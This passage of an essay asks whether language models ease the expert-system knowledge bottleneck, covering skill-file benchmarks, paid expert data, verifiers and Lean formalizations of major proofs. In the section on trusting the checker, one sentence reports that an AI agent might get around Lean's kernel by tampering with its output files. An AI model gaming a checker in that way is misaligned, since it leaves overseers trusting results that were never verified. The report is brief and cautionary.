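Managers at the software company decided who got the assistant first, although a small randomized pilot gave similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomized experiment, which Alibaba ran for four weeks in early 2024 with 5,940 first-year customer-service agents. Alibaba's assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to it shortened the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days whether or not the agent had the assistant.

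The weakest agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, so Ni and colleagues suspected that the assistant had disrupted their way of working.

If the assistant had learned to solve problems as the best agents do, fewer customers should have come back. Alibaba's assistant seems to have improved the manner of the service more than the solutions, much as the derived steps did for tutors. But Alibaba's agents followed fairly standard procedures, so there may have been little problem-solving skill to pass on. At the software company, where a typical chat took 40 minutes and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem, agents with the assistant did reach solutions faster.

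### What the records leave out

Tutoring and customer service by chat are unusually favorable cases for recovering unwritten expertise, because nearly all of the work is text. At the National Coal Board, a repair log might have recorded which part a miner replaced, but probably not the care he took to keep dirt out of the control unit. A model that read only the log could not learn that precaution. Builders of expert systems avoided manual skills, so this limit matters more for tacit knowledge in general than for the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

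Written records of mental work can also mislead. d'Agapeyeff found that people readily admitted to writing up their decisions as neat logical steps that had little to do with how they had decided. General practitioners, for instance, seemed to jump to a diagnosis and then check it against the symptoms. A model that learns from case notes may recover the official method, as it would from a textbook. A chat log is different because the messages to the customer are the work itself, not an account written afterwards.

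A model's training data include a great deal about encouraging children, but probably nothing about practices confined to one organization, such as how a particular bank handles an estate of £5,200. For that, the model needs the bank's own files. Suppose they show that staff waived the formalities for estates of £5,100 and £5,200 but required them for one of £7,000. The model could infer that the bank does not apply the legal limit strictly, but not where between £5,200 and £7,000 the bank's real limit lies, or whether the exceptions were sensible practice or mistakes. The expert's reason, that the existing safeguards are good enough for a slightly larger sum, would help with both questions, but somebody would have to ask for it.

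The software company's assistant helped most with fairly rare problems. Any one agent seldom met these, but the company was large enough to have seen them before, so the assistant had examples to learn from. When the assistant had too little training data for a situation, it made no suggestion.

Someone also has to identify which practices are worth copying. Cho and colleagues told GPT-4o which replies came from experts, and the software company had flagged its top performers and recorded whether each chat solved the problem. A bank might not learn for years that it should have insisted on probate, which makes it harder to tell which decisions to copy.

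Finally, a model that spreads experts' knowledge may lead experts to produce less of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. The developers used those conversations to keep training the model. If the best agents stop working out their own answers, the developers will have fewer expert answers to train later versions on when new problems appear.

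## Does expert knowledge still need to be put in formal notation?

Two sentences are enough to state the bank's practice of waiving the formalities for estates slightly over the legal limit, and the reason for it. The builders of an expert system would have had to turn those sentences into rules, because an inference engine can't process English. A language model can, so with the two sentences in its instructions, it could apply them to an estate of £5,200 without anyone having chosen a vocabulary, a certainty factor or an exact upper limit.

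If this works in general, companies can skip encoding, and models' errors in translating text into logic matter much less. Some of the translation experiments support this, since models often judged insurance plans and nondisclosure agreements more accurately by reading the text than by translating it into rules first.

### Two uses for a language model

Allen, Stork and Groth (2023), in *Knowledge Engineering Using Large Language Models*, describe two directions the field could take. One is a hybrid system, in which a language model might draft rules or read documents while conventional software reasons from a formal knowledge base. The other is to use ordinary language as the notation, so that the expert explains the task in a prompt and the model reasons directly from that explanation.

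Allen and colleagues describe traditional knowledge engineering as turning natural language into formal language so that a machine can reason in a predictable, efficient and repeatable way. They cite Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who argues that formal symbols also help people reason, because people can manipulate them by fixed rules without thinking about their meaning, which keeps existing beliefs from biasing the result.

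Working in ordinary language would let experts build systems without training in logic. But Allen and colleagues point out that this assumes a model's reasoning is predictable enough for the job. In 2023 they saw models' tendency to make up facts as an obstacle.

### Four forms of the same advice

Experts now supply knowledge to language models in several forms. The bank's practice could go into any of these:

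- A skill file contains written instructions for one kind of task. The bank's file would state the practice and the reason for it, and an agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps) would read it when handling an estate.
- Retrieved documents are existing texts, such as the bank's manual. Software searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the model's prompt.
- Training examples pair a question with an expert's answer. The bank's expert might explain why an estate of £5,200 needs no probate, and developers would use many such answers to adjust the model itself.
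- A scoring guide lists what a good answer must contain. Here it might give credit for waiving the formalities and for mentioning the safeguards. Developers use such guides to grade a model's answers during training.

When its practice changes, the bank can edit a skill file or a manual, but it can't directly edit the effect of training examples and scoring guides, because that effect is spread through the model's internal numbers.

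### Dialogue in place of rules

In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) propose producing training examples through conversation. They argue that the interview methods of the 1980s were designed to produce if-then rules, whereas a language model can learn from reasoning in natural language, so nobody has to translate what the expert says into rules.

In Zou and Xu's method, an expert and a knowledge engineer talk through one of the expert's decisions as equals. The engineer asks about steps the expert skipped, sometimes by changing an assumption the expert never stated. At the bank, the engineer might ask whether the expert would still waive the formalities if the heirs were in dispute. They then transcribe the recorded conversation and edit it into examples. Zou and Xu report that an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 examples.

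Zou and Xu tested the method on fiction writing, with 20 examples from dialogue and 20 that the same expert had written alone. Three language models rated all 40. The dialogues averaged 4.80 for the naturalness of the reasoning, and the solo texts averaged 1.30. The dialogues were not significantly more complete, and the solo texts contained significantly more information for their length. They conclude that experts who write alone record polished conclusions and leave out the reasoning, much as the physician at Minnesota did when he taught diagnosis.

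The test is small, and the two people in the dialogues were Zou and Xu themselves. It's also unsurprising that conversation sounds more natural than an essay. The ratings apply to the text, so they don't show whether a model trained on it would make better decisions.

Even if the method works, it removes only the need to encode the knowledge. The engineer still has to elicit it from the expert, and needs to be unusually good at doing so. Zou and Xu want someone who knows enough to follow the expert but too little to share the expert's assumptions, and they recommend spending more on choosing the right pair of engineer and expert than on refining the procedure. They also warn that a defensive expert may give convincing reasons that played no part in the decision, which are almost impossible to remove afterwards.

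### What AI companies pay for expertise

A computer can test whether code runs, which gives a model clear feedback as it learns to program, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* that AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to spell out what good work is.

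The article describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform every week, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a Time magazine investigation that put each major lab's spending on human-made training data at roughly $1 billion a year, about five times the usual estimate of Cyc's total cost. However, the $1 billion figure comes secondhand from a recruiting company's blog, and it covers both beginners paid $15 an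 hour and specialists paid more than $500.

### How much a skill file helps

The best evidence on skill files comes from an experiment in *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026). Its 84 tasks came from 11 fields and included analyzing flood risk and preparing a financial report. About 30% of the tasks would each take a specialist more than four hours. Each result was checked for correctness by an automatic test.

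Li and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software on the tasks, first without any skill file and then with human-written ones. They also tested five of the combinations with instructions that the agent wrote for itself before starting. The human-written files had to apply to a whole class of problems, so the researchers rejected any that contained a task's answer, its file names or the exact commands that would solve it.

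Over 7,308 runs, the human-written files raised the average pass rate from about 24% to 41%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points. The files that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Some were too vague. For example, an agent might write that it should use a certain data-processing library without saying how. In manufacturing and finance, agents often didn't recognize that they needed specialist knowledge.

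The gain varied widely between fields:

| Field | No skill file | Human-written file | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues think the files helped most where the models' training had covered the procedures least. That is plausible, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that the fields may also have differed in their tasks, the strictness of their tests and the quality of their files. In a later version of *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) regrouped the tasks into eight fields, and the gains varied less, from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. This version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, including newer models,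 and its average gain was almost the same, at 16.6 points.

### When instructions make things worse

In the February experiment, human-written files lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, by up to 39 points. In the later version, they lowered it on 13 of 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some files prescribed a far more elaborate procedure than the task needed. Others replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen on its own, or had it use software that it couldn't debug. In each case, the file described one correct procedure but not when to use something simpler.

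In the later version, short and medium-length instructions added about 19 to 22 points, while exhaustive documentation added less than one. Tasks that came with four or more skill files gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. An expert who tries to write down everything about a task will probably produce a poor skill file. The expert has to include what the model doesn't already know, which is hard to judge without watching it work.

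Li and colleagues found that the skill files for the ten tasks that gained most tended to include ready-made programs with well-chosen settings, exact file formats, and conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy. Some of the benefit of "natural-language" skills therefore came from code, which is a formal notation. They also didn't compare the skill files with irrelevant text of the same length, so we can't tell exactly which part of a file helped.

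### Skills that agents learn from practice

Li and colleagues concluded from the February result that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading. Later experiments suggest that this is true of first drafts, but that models can improve them with reliable feedback.

In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, April 2026), human-written skills raised an agent's accuracy from 10% to 75%, and the best automatic method closed about 45% of that gap. Several rounds of revision helped when a "teacher" with access to the human-written skill answered the agent's questions, but agents that only reviewed their own work tended to drift. The choice of tasks favored the human-written skills, because the benchmark included only tasks that an agent could solve with the human-written skill and usually failed without it.

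In July 2026, Peng, Yin and colleagues published *EvoClawBench*, in which agents attempted a task, wrote a skill from the experience, and started again. One model improved from 91% to 94.5%, while another fell from 78% to 1%. The second model produced no skill files, so the procedure itself may have failed. Where Peng and colleagues report token use, writing and using skills took roughly two and a half to five times as many tokens as just doing the task.

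By October, practice had produced better skills than people had, at least on average. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies records of failed attempts, proposes changes to the skill, and submits them to a separate reviewer, which is also a model. It follows a written procedure for doing this, and it had earlier used the same method to improve the procedure. These are the pass rates of GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with four of the eight fields shown separately:

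| Skill file | All tasks | Mathematics | Natural science | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 28.9% |
| Written by the agent in one go | 42.9% | 36.0% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| Written by people | 56.4% | 40.0% | 67.1% | 68.6% | 37.8% |
| Refined through practice | 60.7% | 92.0% | 57.1% | 51.4% | 26.7% |

Much of the refined skills' lead comes from mathematics, media work and software engineering. Skills written by people scored about 10 points higher in natural science, 17 in cybersecurity and 11 in finance. In cybersecurity and finance, the refined skills were no better than having no skills. Each field has only 5 to 14 tasks, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that practice doesn't yet replace specialist knowledge in every field.

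In November, *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains. GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without a skill and 90 with the first draft of one it wrote itself. After up to five revisions, it had solved 143. Two other models improved similarly. But each revision also gave the agent another attempt at the same task, and the process stopped as soon as the agent passed. The experiment shows that agents can repair instructions for a task they will repeat, but it is weaker evidence about new tasks.

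All these methods need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and Tao and colleagues say theirs suits only tasks where an automatic test can do this reliably. Someone therefore has to define a correct result precisely enough for a computer to check, even if nobody has to write down how to reach it. This is fairly easy for a calculation but would be much harder for the bank's estates.

### Can a file pass on an expert's judgment?

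A skill file can also come from an expert's published work. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) describes a program that takes a person's name, searches for their essays, talks and interviews, and compiles the recurring ideas into a file for an agent. The file for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, includes the idea that people understand an algorithm properly only once they have built it themselves. In eight recorded runs, the program took about seven minutes per file. It also checks the quotations it extracts against the source text, and it rejected 13% of them.

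Kassis tested files for four experts. An agent with the file answered all 20 obscure questions about the experts' views correctly, while agents without access to the sources answered at most 10. The comparison favored the file because Kassis had written the questions from the sources used to make it. A simple keyword search of those sources was enough to answer 15 to 17, so most of the benefit came from having the text available. The test was too small to show whether summarizing the text helped further.

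The file's effect on decisions is unknown because the tests were too easy to show any improvement. Kassis gave the agent engineering tasks with planted problems, and it found 94% to 97% of the problems with or without a file. It also scored at least 94% on new situations that called for the experts' principles. A harder test would use cases that the expert and the model without a file would decide differently, such as the bank's waiver for an estate over the legal limit.

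Agents don't always open a file available to them. When Kassis left the choice to the agent, it loaded the file in only 5 of 16 runs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most evidence for skills comes from tests where someone had already chosen the right one, whereas a working agent has to choose from the installed library.

### Some rules in code, others in English

Engineers at Siemens combined both kinds of notation. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin et al., 2026) describes their agent, which draws charts for software that searches for better engineering designs, such as a lighter battery that is just as strong. The engineers interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each.

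The simulation expert's first rule was that a study wasn't finished until the search had converged, meaning that further attempts had stopped improving the design. The engineers wrote this check as a Python function, and its report went into the model's prompt. The visualization expert's advice went into the prompt in English, including instructions to show no more than two quantities on a chart of the search's progress and to draw a dashed line for any that had not converged. When early charts turned out badly, the engineers went back for more rules.

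Twelve people rated charts for five requests on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60, and a language model that could only look up manuals and code examples averaged 0.85. In one case the lookup-only model plotted 14 quantities at once, on an axis so long that the chart was useless. The agent chose a sensible scale and used dashed lines as the expert had advised.

The experts' knowledge clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of it had to be in code, because the simpler system had neither the code nor the advice. Ulan uulu and colleagues say that neither was enough alone in early trials, but they give no scores. They also describe the visualization advice as tacit and impossible to reduce to simple rules, but one piece of it, "use a dashed line if the quantity has not converged", is an if-then rule that the expert had stated outright.

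A better reason for the division may be how easily people would notice a mistake. A chart with 14 flat lines is obviously useless, but a chart of an unfinished study can look fine, so it makes sense to have a program that runs the same way every time check whether the study is finished.

### What formal notation still guarantees

A conventional inference engine always gives the same answer from the same rules and facts, but an agent with a skill file may not. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, the agent never completed two of the tasks without a skill, and with a human-written one it completed them in fewer than 40% of attempts, although the instructions were the same each time. Small lapses also add up. If an agent followed each of 20 instructions 99% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all 20 in only about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

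Formal rules are also easier to check against one another, because a solver can prove that two of them conflict. Li and colleagues suspect that conflicting advice between skill files is one reason tasks with many files gained less, but they had no comparable way to prove it.

When MYCIN reached a wrong diagnosis, TEIRESIAS could display the rule responsible, because the engine had used that rule. A language model can also generate an explanation for its answer, but it may have reached the answer some other way. In February, Li and colleagues noticed that agents running in OpenAI's Codex software often acknowledged a skill file and then solved the task in their own way.

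Tan and colleagues try to determine, after a run, which instructions an agent followed. In their example, a skill includes an instruction to give the total of some orders in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides no conversion is needed, and reports the total in euros. A second model reads the record of the run and labels each instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant. Without these labels, the agents repaired about a fifth fewer failures on one set of tasks. But the labels are a model's opinion, and the agent that revises the skill can dispute them.

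For many tasks, good results matter more than proof. A person can look at a chart or read a draft letter before using it, and an automatic test can check a calculation. Proof matters more when nobody reviews each result and mistakes are costly or unfair. A benefits office should treat applicants in the same circumstances alike and be able to tell a rejected applicant which provision applied. A company that lets an agent make payments will want a spending limit that the agent cannot overlook.

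In such cases a company can write the few critical rules in code and leave the rest in English. The benefits office could have a model read the application and a conventional program apply the income limit and the rule about students. The program would apply these rules exactly as written and record which ones it used, but its decision could still be wrong if a rule had an exception in the wrong place or the model had misread the applicant's income.

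## Has the total cost fallen, or has it moved to checking and maintenance?

A language model can now write in seconds a rule that took R1's builders an hour or more. Some researchers conclude that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is gone. Others think much of the work has only moved, because somebody still has to check the model's rules, update them and take responsibility for their errors.

### The case that the bottleneck is gone

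The computer scientist Ross King led the project that built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast and tested them with its own experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) admires the old expert systems because anyone could inspect their reasoning, but he accepts the usual account of the bottleneck. He argues that most explicit human knowledge is in written texts, and that until recently computers could not translate those texts into formal notation on a large scale. This kept builders from making expert systems comprehensive enough or keeping them up to date.

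King thinks that language models remove this obstacle. He proposes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. A language model reads scientific papers and picks out each claim, along with its conditions, quantities and source.
2. It translates the claims into formal notation, using the terms of an established ontology.
3. Conventional software checks the syntax, looks for contradictions and works out what follows from the claims.
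4. The system links every claim to its evidence and marks whatever is uncertain or missing.
5. People or experiments settle the unresolved claims, and the system stores those that pass.

King concludes that "certified scientific knowledge can now be generated at scale" and expects computers to build and update the knowledge bases of a new generation of expert systems.

If this works, people need to handle only the claims that the software can't settle. The saving depends on how many of those there are, and on how many wrong claims the software accepts. A misread claim that contradicts nothing else can pass every test in the third step, as the benefit rule with the misplaced exception would have done. King acknowledges that models still make mistakes, especially when a paper contains complicated tables or leaves conditions unstated. His argument also covers only knowledge that somebody has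 written down.

### A knowledge source that needs checking

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also use language models to do the knowledge engineer's job, but they trust the models less. They call a language model an approximate source of knowledge, trained on what people told each other on the web. It is easy to get knowledge from the model if one accepts that some of it will be wrong.

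They work on planning, in which a program must find a series of actions that reaches a goal. In their design, an expert and a language model first describe which actions are possible, what each one requires and what it changes. The expert corrects and approves this description once for each field. The language model then proposes plans, and a conventional program called a verifier tests them against the description. When a plan fails, the verifier reports the faults and the model tries again. The expert stays out of this loop because answering every failed attempt would take far too much time.

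With up to 15 rounds of such feedback, a language model solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems. GPT-4 solved only about a third in a single attempt. Models are much better now, so the claim in the paper's title that they can't plan by themselves is out of date. The argument for a verifier has held up better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up that tested OpenAI's o1 model, argues that high accuracy isn't enough for a safety-critical system if nobody can inspect how it reaches its answers. Using a verifier can also be cheap. The small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% on one set of problems for $2.48 by making up to 50 attempts.

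The guarantee holds only if the description the expert approved is correct. About a fifth of the problem reports on R1 came from incorrect component descriptions, and a verifier using the same descriptions would have approved the same faulty orders. The expert's approval is therefore critical, and it has to be repeated if the product range keeps changing.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) suggests a similar division of labor for Cyc, the project Lenat founded, in which language models could propose new assertions. Until then, people added an assertion only after checking that it was normally true, stating it as generally as possible, and choosing the contexts in which it held.

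In an early trial, Cyc's developers asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether the listener had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date. The result amazed them at first glance, but they then noticed that the translation had the date touching the blue object, got several other terms wrong, and left out the listener.

Lenat and Marcus still thought a garbled draft might be less work to start from than English alone. Cyc would repair the draft as far as it could, then test whether it could already prove or disprove the result. Cyc's builders could also train the model on assertions they already had in both English and correct formal versions. Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but the first impression of Cyc's developers is still a warning that it takes an expert to reject a plausible draft. Cyc's own test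 for contradictions also works only where its knowledge base already contains something about the subject.

Responsibility for decisions is another reason to think the cost has moved rather than fallen. If a benefits office wrongly rejects an applicant, it has to explain and correct the decision, whether a person or a language model wrote the rule. An official who approves a rule without understanding it puts applicants at risk of such errors. To approve it responsibly, the official has to do some of the thinking that went into writing rules by hand.

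### A budget with invented numbers

A simple budget shows how much these arguments matter. The records of PUFF and R1 don't divide their costs neatly into elicitation, encoding, checking and maintenance, so the shares below are invented. Suppose a project used to cost 100 units, with 30 each for elicitation and encoding and 20 each for checking and maintenance. The columns to the right add one change at a time, except that the last one leaves checking at its old cost:

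| Work | Before | Encoding 20 times cheaper | Elicitation also halved | Checking also doubled | Maintenance halved instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Encoding | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Checking | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Maintenance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 71.5 | 56.5 | 76.5 | 46.5 |

Making encoding 20 times cheaper cuts its cost from 30 to 1.5, but the total falls only from 100 to 71.5 because the other three kinds of work still cost 70. Making encoding free would save only another 1.5, whereas halving the cost of elicitation would save another 15 and bring the total to 56.5.

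Extra checking could cancel these gains. If the saving is only in encoding, it disappears once checking rises to 48.5, about 2.4 times its previous level. If there is also a saving in elicitation, checking would have to more than triple, to 63.5. An increase is plausible, because an engineer who wrote a rule after talking to the expert already knew what it was supposed to mean, while someone reviewing a model's rule has to work that out from the source and the formula.

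The budget is also based on people building the same system as before. If encoding becomes much less work, they may encode ten times as much and then have ten times as much to check.

### How much review do generated rules need?

Computers can do part of the checking. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, the experiment with 714 sentences about who may see or change what, uses two automatic checks to choose which sentences a person should review. One uses a language model to assess whether each sentence states the rule derived from it, and the other uses fixed tests to find suspicious patterns in the rules.

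Together they sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. A reviewer who corrected all 26 would reduce the share of faulty sentences from 4.3% to 0.7% while reading only about a tenth of the sentences. Whether the remaining five errors are acceptable depends on the policy, since a single wrong permission could expose a confidential file. With a different language model as the judge, the results were almost the same, with 73 sentences sent and 24 errors caught.

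The language model had done better in an easier test, where it found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted, such as a rule about all patient records when the sentence mentioned only one part of them. But in the most common real error, the translation recorded that one thing belonged to another and left out the permission or duty itself, so the language model had no rule to judge. One of the fixed tests, written for this case, flagged 11 sentences, ten of which had been translated wrongly, but somebody had to know about that kind of error to write the test.

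*SAGE* (2026), which derives rules from company guidelines, sent a larger share of its rules to people for review. After the system removed duplicates, 3,779 rules remained. An automatic judge approved 71.4% of them and left the other 1,081 (28.6%) for human reviewers. If each rule took five minutes, which is a guess, the reviewers would need about 90 hours. The system's measured rate of invented content was 3.2%, which would be about 120 of the 3,779 rules. Any of those that the judge approved would go into use without human review.

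When people do check generated rules, they reject a noticeable minority. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for telling similar categories apart. Its three authors each reviewed 50 rules for the online retailer Flipkart and accepted 87.3% on average, rejecting about one in eight. They were judging their own system, which may have made them lenient. They recommend that experts in the field approve every rule before anyone uses it in a high-stakes application.

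Errors of form need much less human attention. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), models wrote rules for detecting attacks on computer networks, and software returned any invalid rule to the model for correction. One of the better models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, needed an average of 0.76 corrections per rule. Most rules were either valid at once or took several attempts, but the software and the model handled the repairs between them. Checking form can therefore be counted as part of encoding, which takes little human effort, but deciding whether a valid rule is the right one still takes a lot.

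### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favorable case for King's argument, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians write computer-checkable proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Writing a proof this way used to be extremely slow, because Lean requires every step, including those that ordinary proofs leave for readers to fill in.

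Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof takes up 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a project in 2024 to translate a proof into Lean, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had a five-year grant for it. In September 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models finished the job in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the only mathematical help people gave them was occasional instructions about which part to do next.

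*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, two months later, 1,000 agents running a newer model repeated the task in 28.7 hours. Their proof was a seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens. But the second team had a head start, because it was given much of its vocabulary and plan in advance. It received 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, and 47 results the first team had already proved.

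Anthropic published the number of tokens but not the cost. The first team's models produced about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the newer model's price as $40 per million. At that price, the first team's output would cost about $240,000 and the second team's about $80,000. The true cost would be higher, since these estimates leave out everything the agents read. Even several times as much would be modest for work that mathematicians had expected to take years.

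In October, agents also formalized the longest proof in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

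The translation also exposed errors in the published work. Most were small, such as misprints in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom described 34 as noteworthy. The biggest was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found the problem and proved the theorem another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Here encoding caught errors that human readers had missed for decades, rather than creating extra checking.

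### What people still have to read

If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, a reader can believe the result without reading all 43 million lines. The reader has to confirm only that the final statement and the definitions it depends on mean what mathematicians intended. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, but a small mistake in formalizing it would still matter. If the formal version accidentally required c to be smaller than a, aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ and the equation could never hold. Lean would then accept a correct proof of a few lines, but it would not prove Fermat's theorem.

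Anthropic guarded against this by having a program compare the theorem with the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. People had already written and examined that version. The classification theorem takes more reading, because its statement lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If a definition were too broad and accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. But mathematicians agree on what these groups are. In a discussion on the chat site where Lean's users talk about their work (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant expected the exceptional groups to be easy to define, because each has a known short description, but expected proofs about them to be much harder. For MYCIN's builders, by contrast, naming the concepts was the hardest part of the work.

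Readers also have to trust the checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a bug that made Lean appear to accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers soon had a fix. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) lists ways an AI agent might get around the kernel, such as tampering with the files it produces. These problems are serious, but one repair to the checker protects every proof it checks afterwards, whereas no comparable repair exists for a thousand separate misreadings of a law.

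### A correct proof with poor definitions

A correct proof can still be hard to build on. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, measured this in a smaller project, a Lean proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by defining its terms conveniently. They also gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. The work then took this long:

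| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Agent writes a complete proof | nine active days |
| Expert reviews it | one week |
| Agents make the requested changes | about two weeks |

The review found that only one of the 62 definitions the agent had written itself was good. Some named things that didn't need a name. Others covered only the special case the proof required, although mathematicians would want the general one. Anyone who built on these definitions would have to convert every result to a more useful form, which can be harder than starting again.

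Agents handled specific requests well, renaming files and removing unnecessary conditions from the theorems that the reviewer had listed. When asked to look for similar improvements themselves, they found almost none, and the definitions were no better after the second round. When asked for a small set of general results about a central concept, they instead added a new result whenever a later proof needed one, until the file ran to almost 800 lines. McDermott had warned that R1 would grow convoluted in much the same way.

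At standard prices, using the models would have cost about $13,000, including about $10,000 for rereading stored text. Ilin and Nugent used a $200 subscription instead.

In this project, review and repair took about twice as long as writing the proof. But these are calendar times, and agents did most of the repairs, so we can't conclude that human labor doubled. The theorem was already proved before the review began, and the expert was judging whether other people could use the code. That matters for a shared library, but much less for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

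Testa, who helps to maintain large collections of Lean code, made a similar complaint to an audience in March 2026. He said that AI-written definitions and statements tend to be harder to maintain than human-written ones, and are more likely to mean something other than what was intended. Later models may be better. After reviewing the first Fermat proof, Buzzard said that such work was now "robust enough to be built upon". That is one mathematician's opinion of one project, but Ilin and Nugent's agents date from the spring, and models improved quickly over the summer.

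An expert system is expensive to maintain when its code is hard to build on. A rule can give the right answer on every test case but cover only the current product, or repeat a condition found in 20 other rules. Ordinary tests won't detect these problems, which make more work for whoever has to change the rule later.

### Why medicine and law have no such checker

A computer can check a mathematical proof because a theorem only has to follow from the axioms, but whether a rule for diagnosing infections is right depends on what happens to patients. A solver can show that the rule is consistent with a hospital's other rules, but a consistent set of rules can still be wrong. The closest substitute for a proof checker is a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and even a large collection may not include a patient for whom the rule fails. King proposes testing doubtful scientific claims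 by experiment. Medicine can do this too, but a clinical trial takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean.

In law, the right answer depends partly on what judges will decide and what a text's writers intended. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against a company's policies. A language model answers questions about each contract, and formal rules combine the answers. Legal reviewers raised two points that a logical check would not have. One question was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", and the reviewers noticed that these words added a timing condition that nobody intended. The system could therefore report that a marking requirement was missing from a contract that had one. In another case, the system correctly flagged a clause, but the reviewers read the rest of the agreement and decided that no action was necessary.

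Some legal requirements are also too vague for any pass-or-fail test. Datla and colleagues used a language model to classify which of their generated rules could be tested this way. It classified 86% of the rules from the American health-privacy law as testable, but only 33% of those from the EU's AI Act.

Without a checker, people may turn to another language model to judge the output. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that nobody can write a reliable verifier for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that for the same reason nobody can easily show that a language model's criticism is wrong. A model may therefore seem most convincing as a judge where people have the least evidence that it judges well. The access-control experiment suggests that such judges are useful for choosing what a person should read, but gives less support for letting them make the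 final decision.

Whoever checks a rule must understand both its subject and the formal notation. Newcomb and Ochoa note that people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell whether a formula matches a requirement, and that specialists with the training are scarce and expensive. Many organizations therefore formalize few or none of their requirements. Knowledge engineers once had to encode medicine they didn't understand, whereas a physician reviewing a model's rules may understand the medicine but be unable to read the rules. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving reviewers an English explanation of every formula and a diagram of its behavior over time. Both should help, but a model also writes the explanation, so the reviewer must trust that it describes the formula accurately.

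### When the law or the product changes

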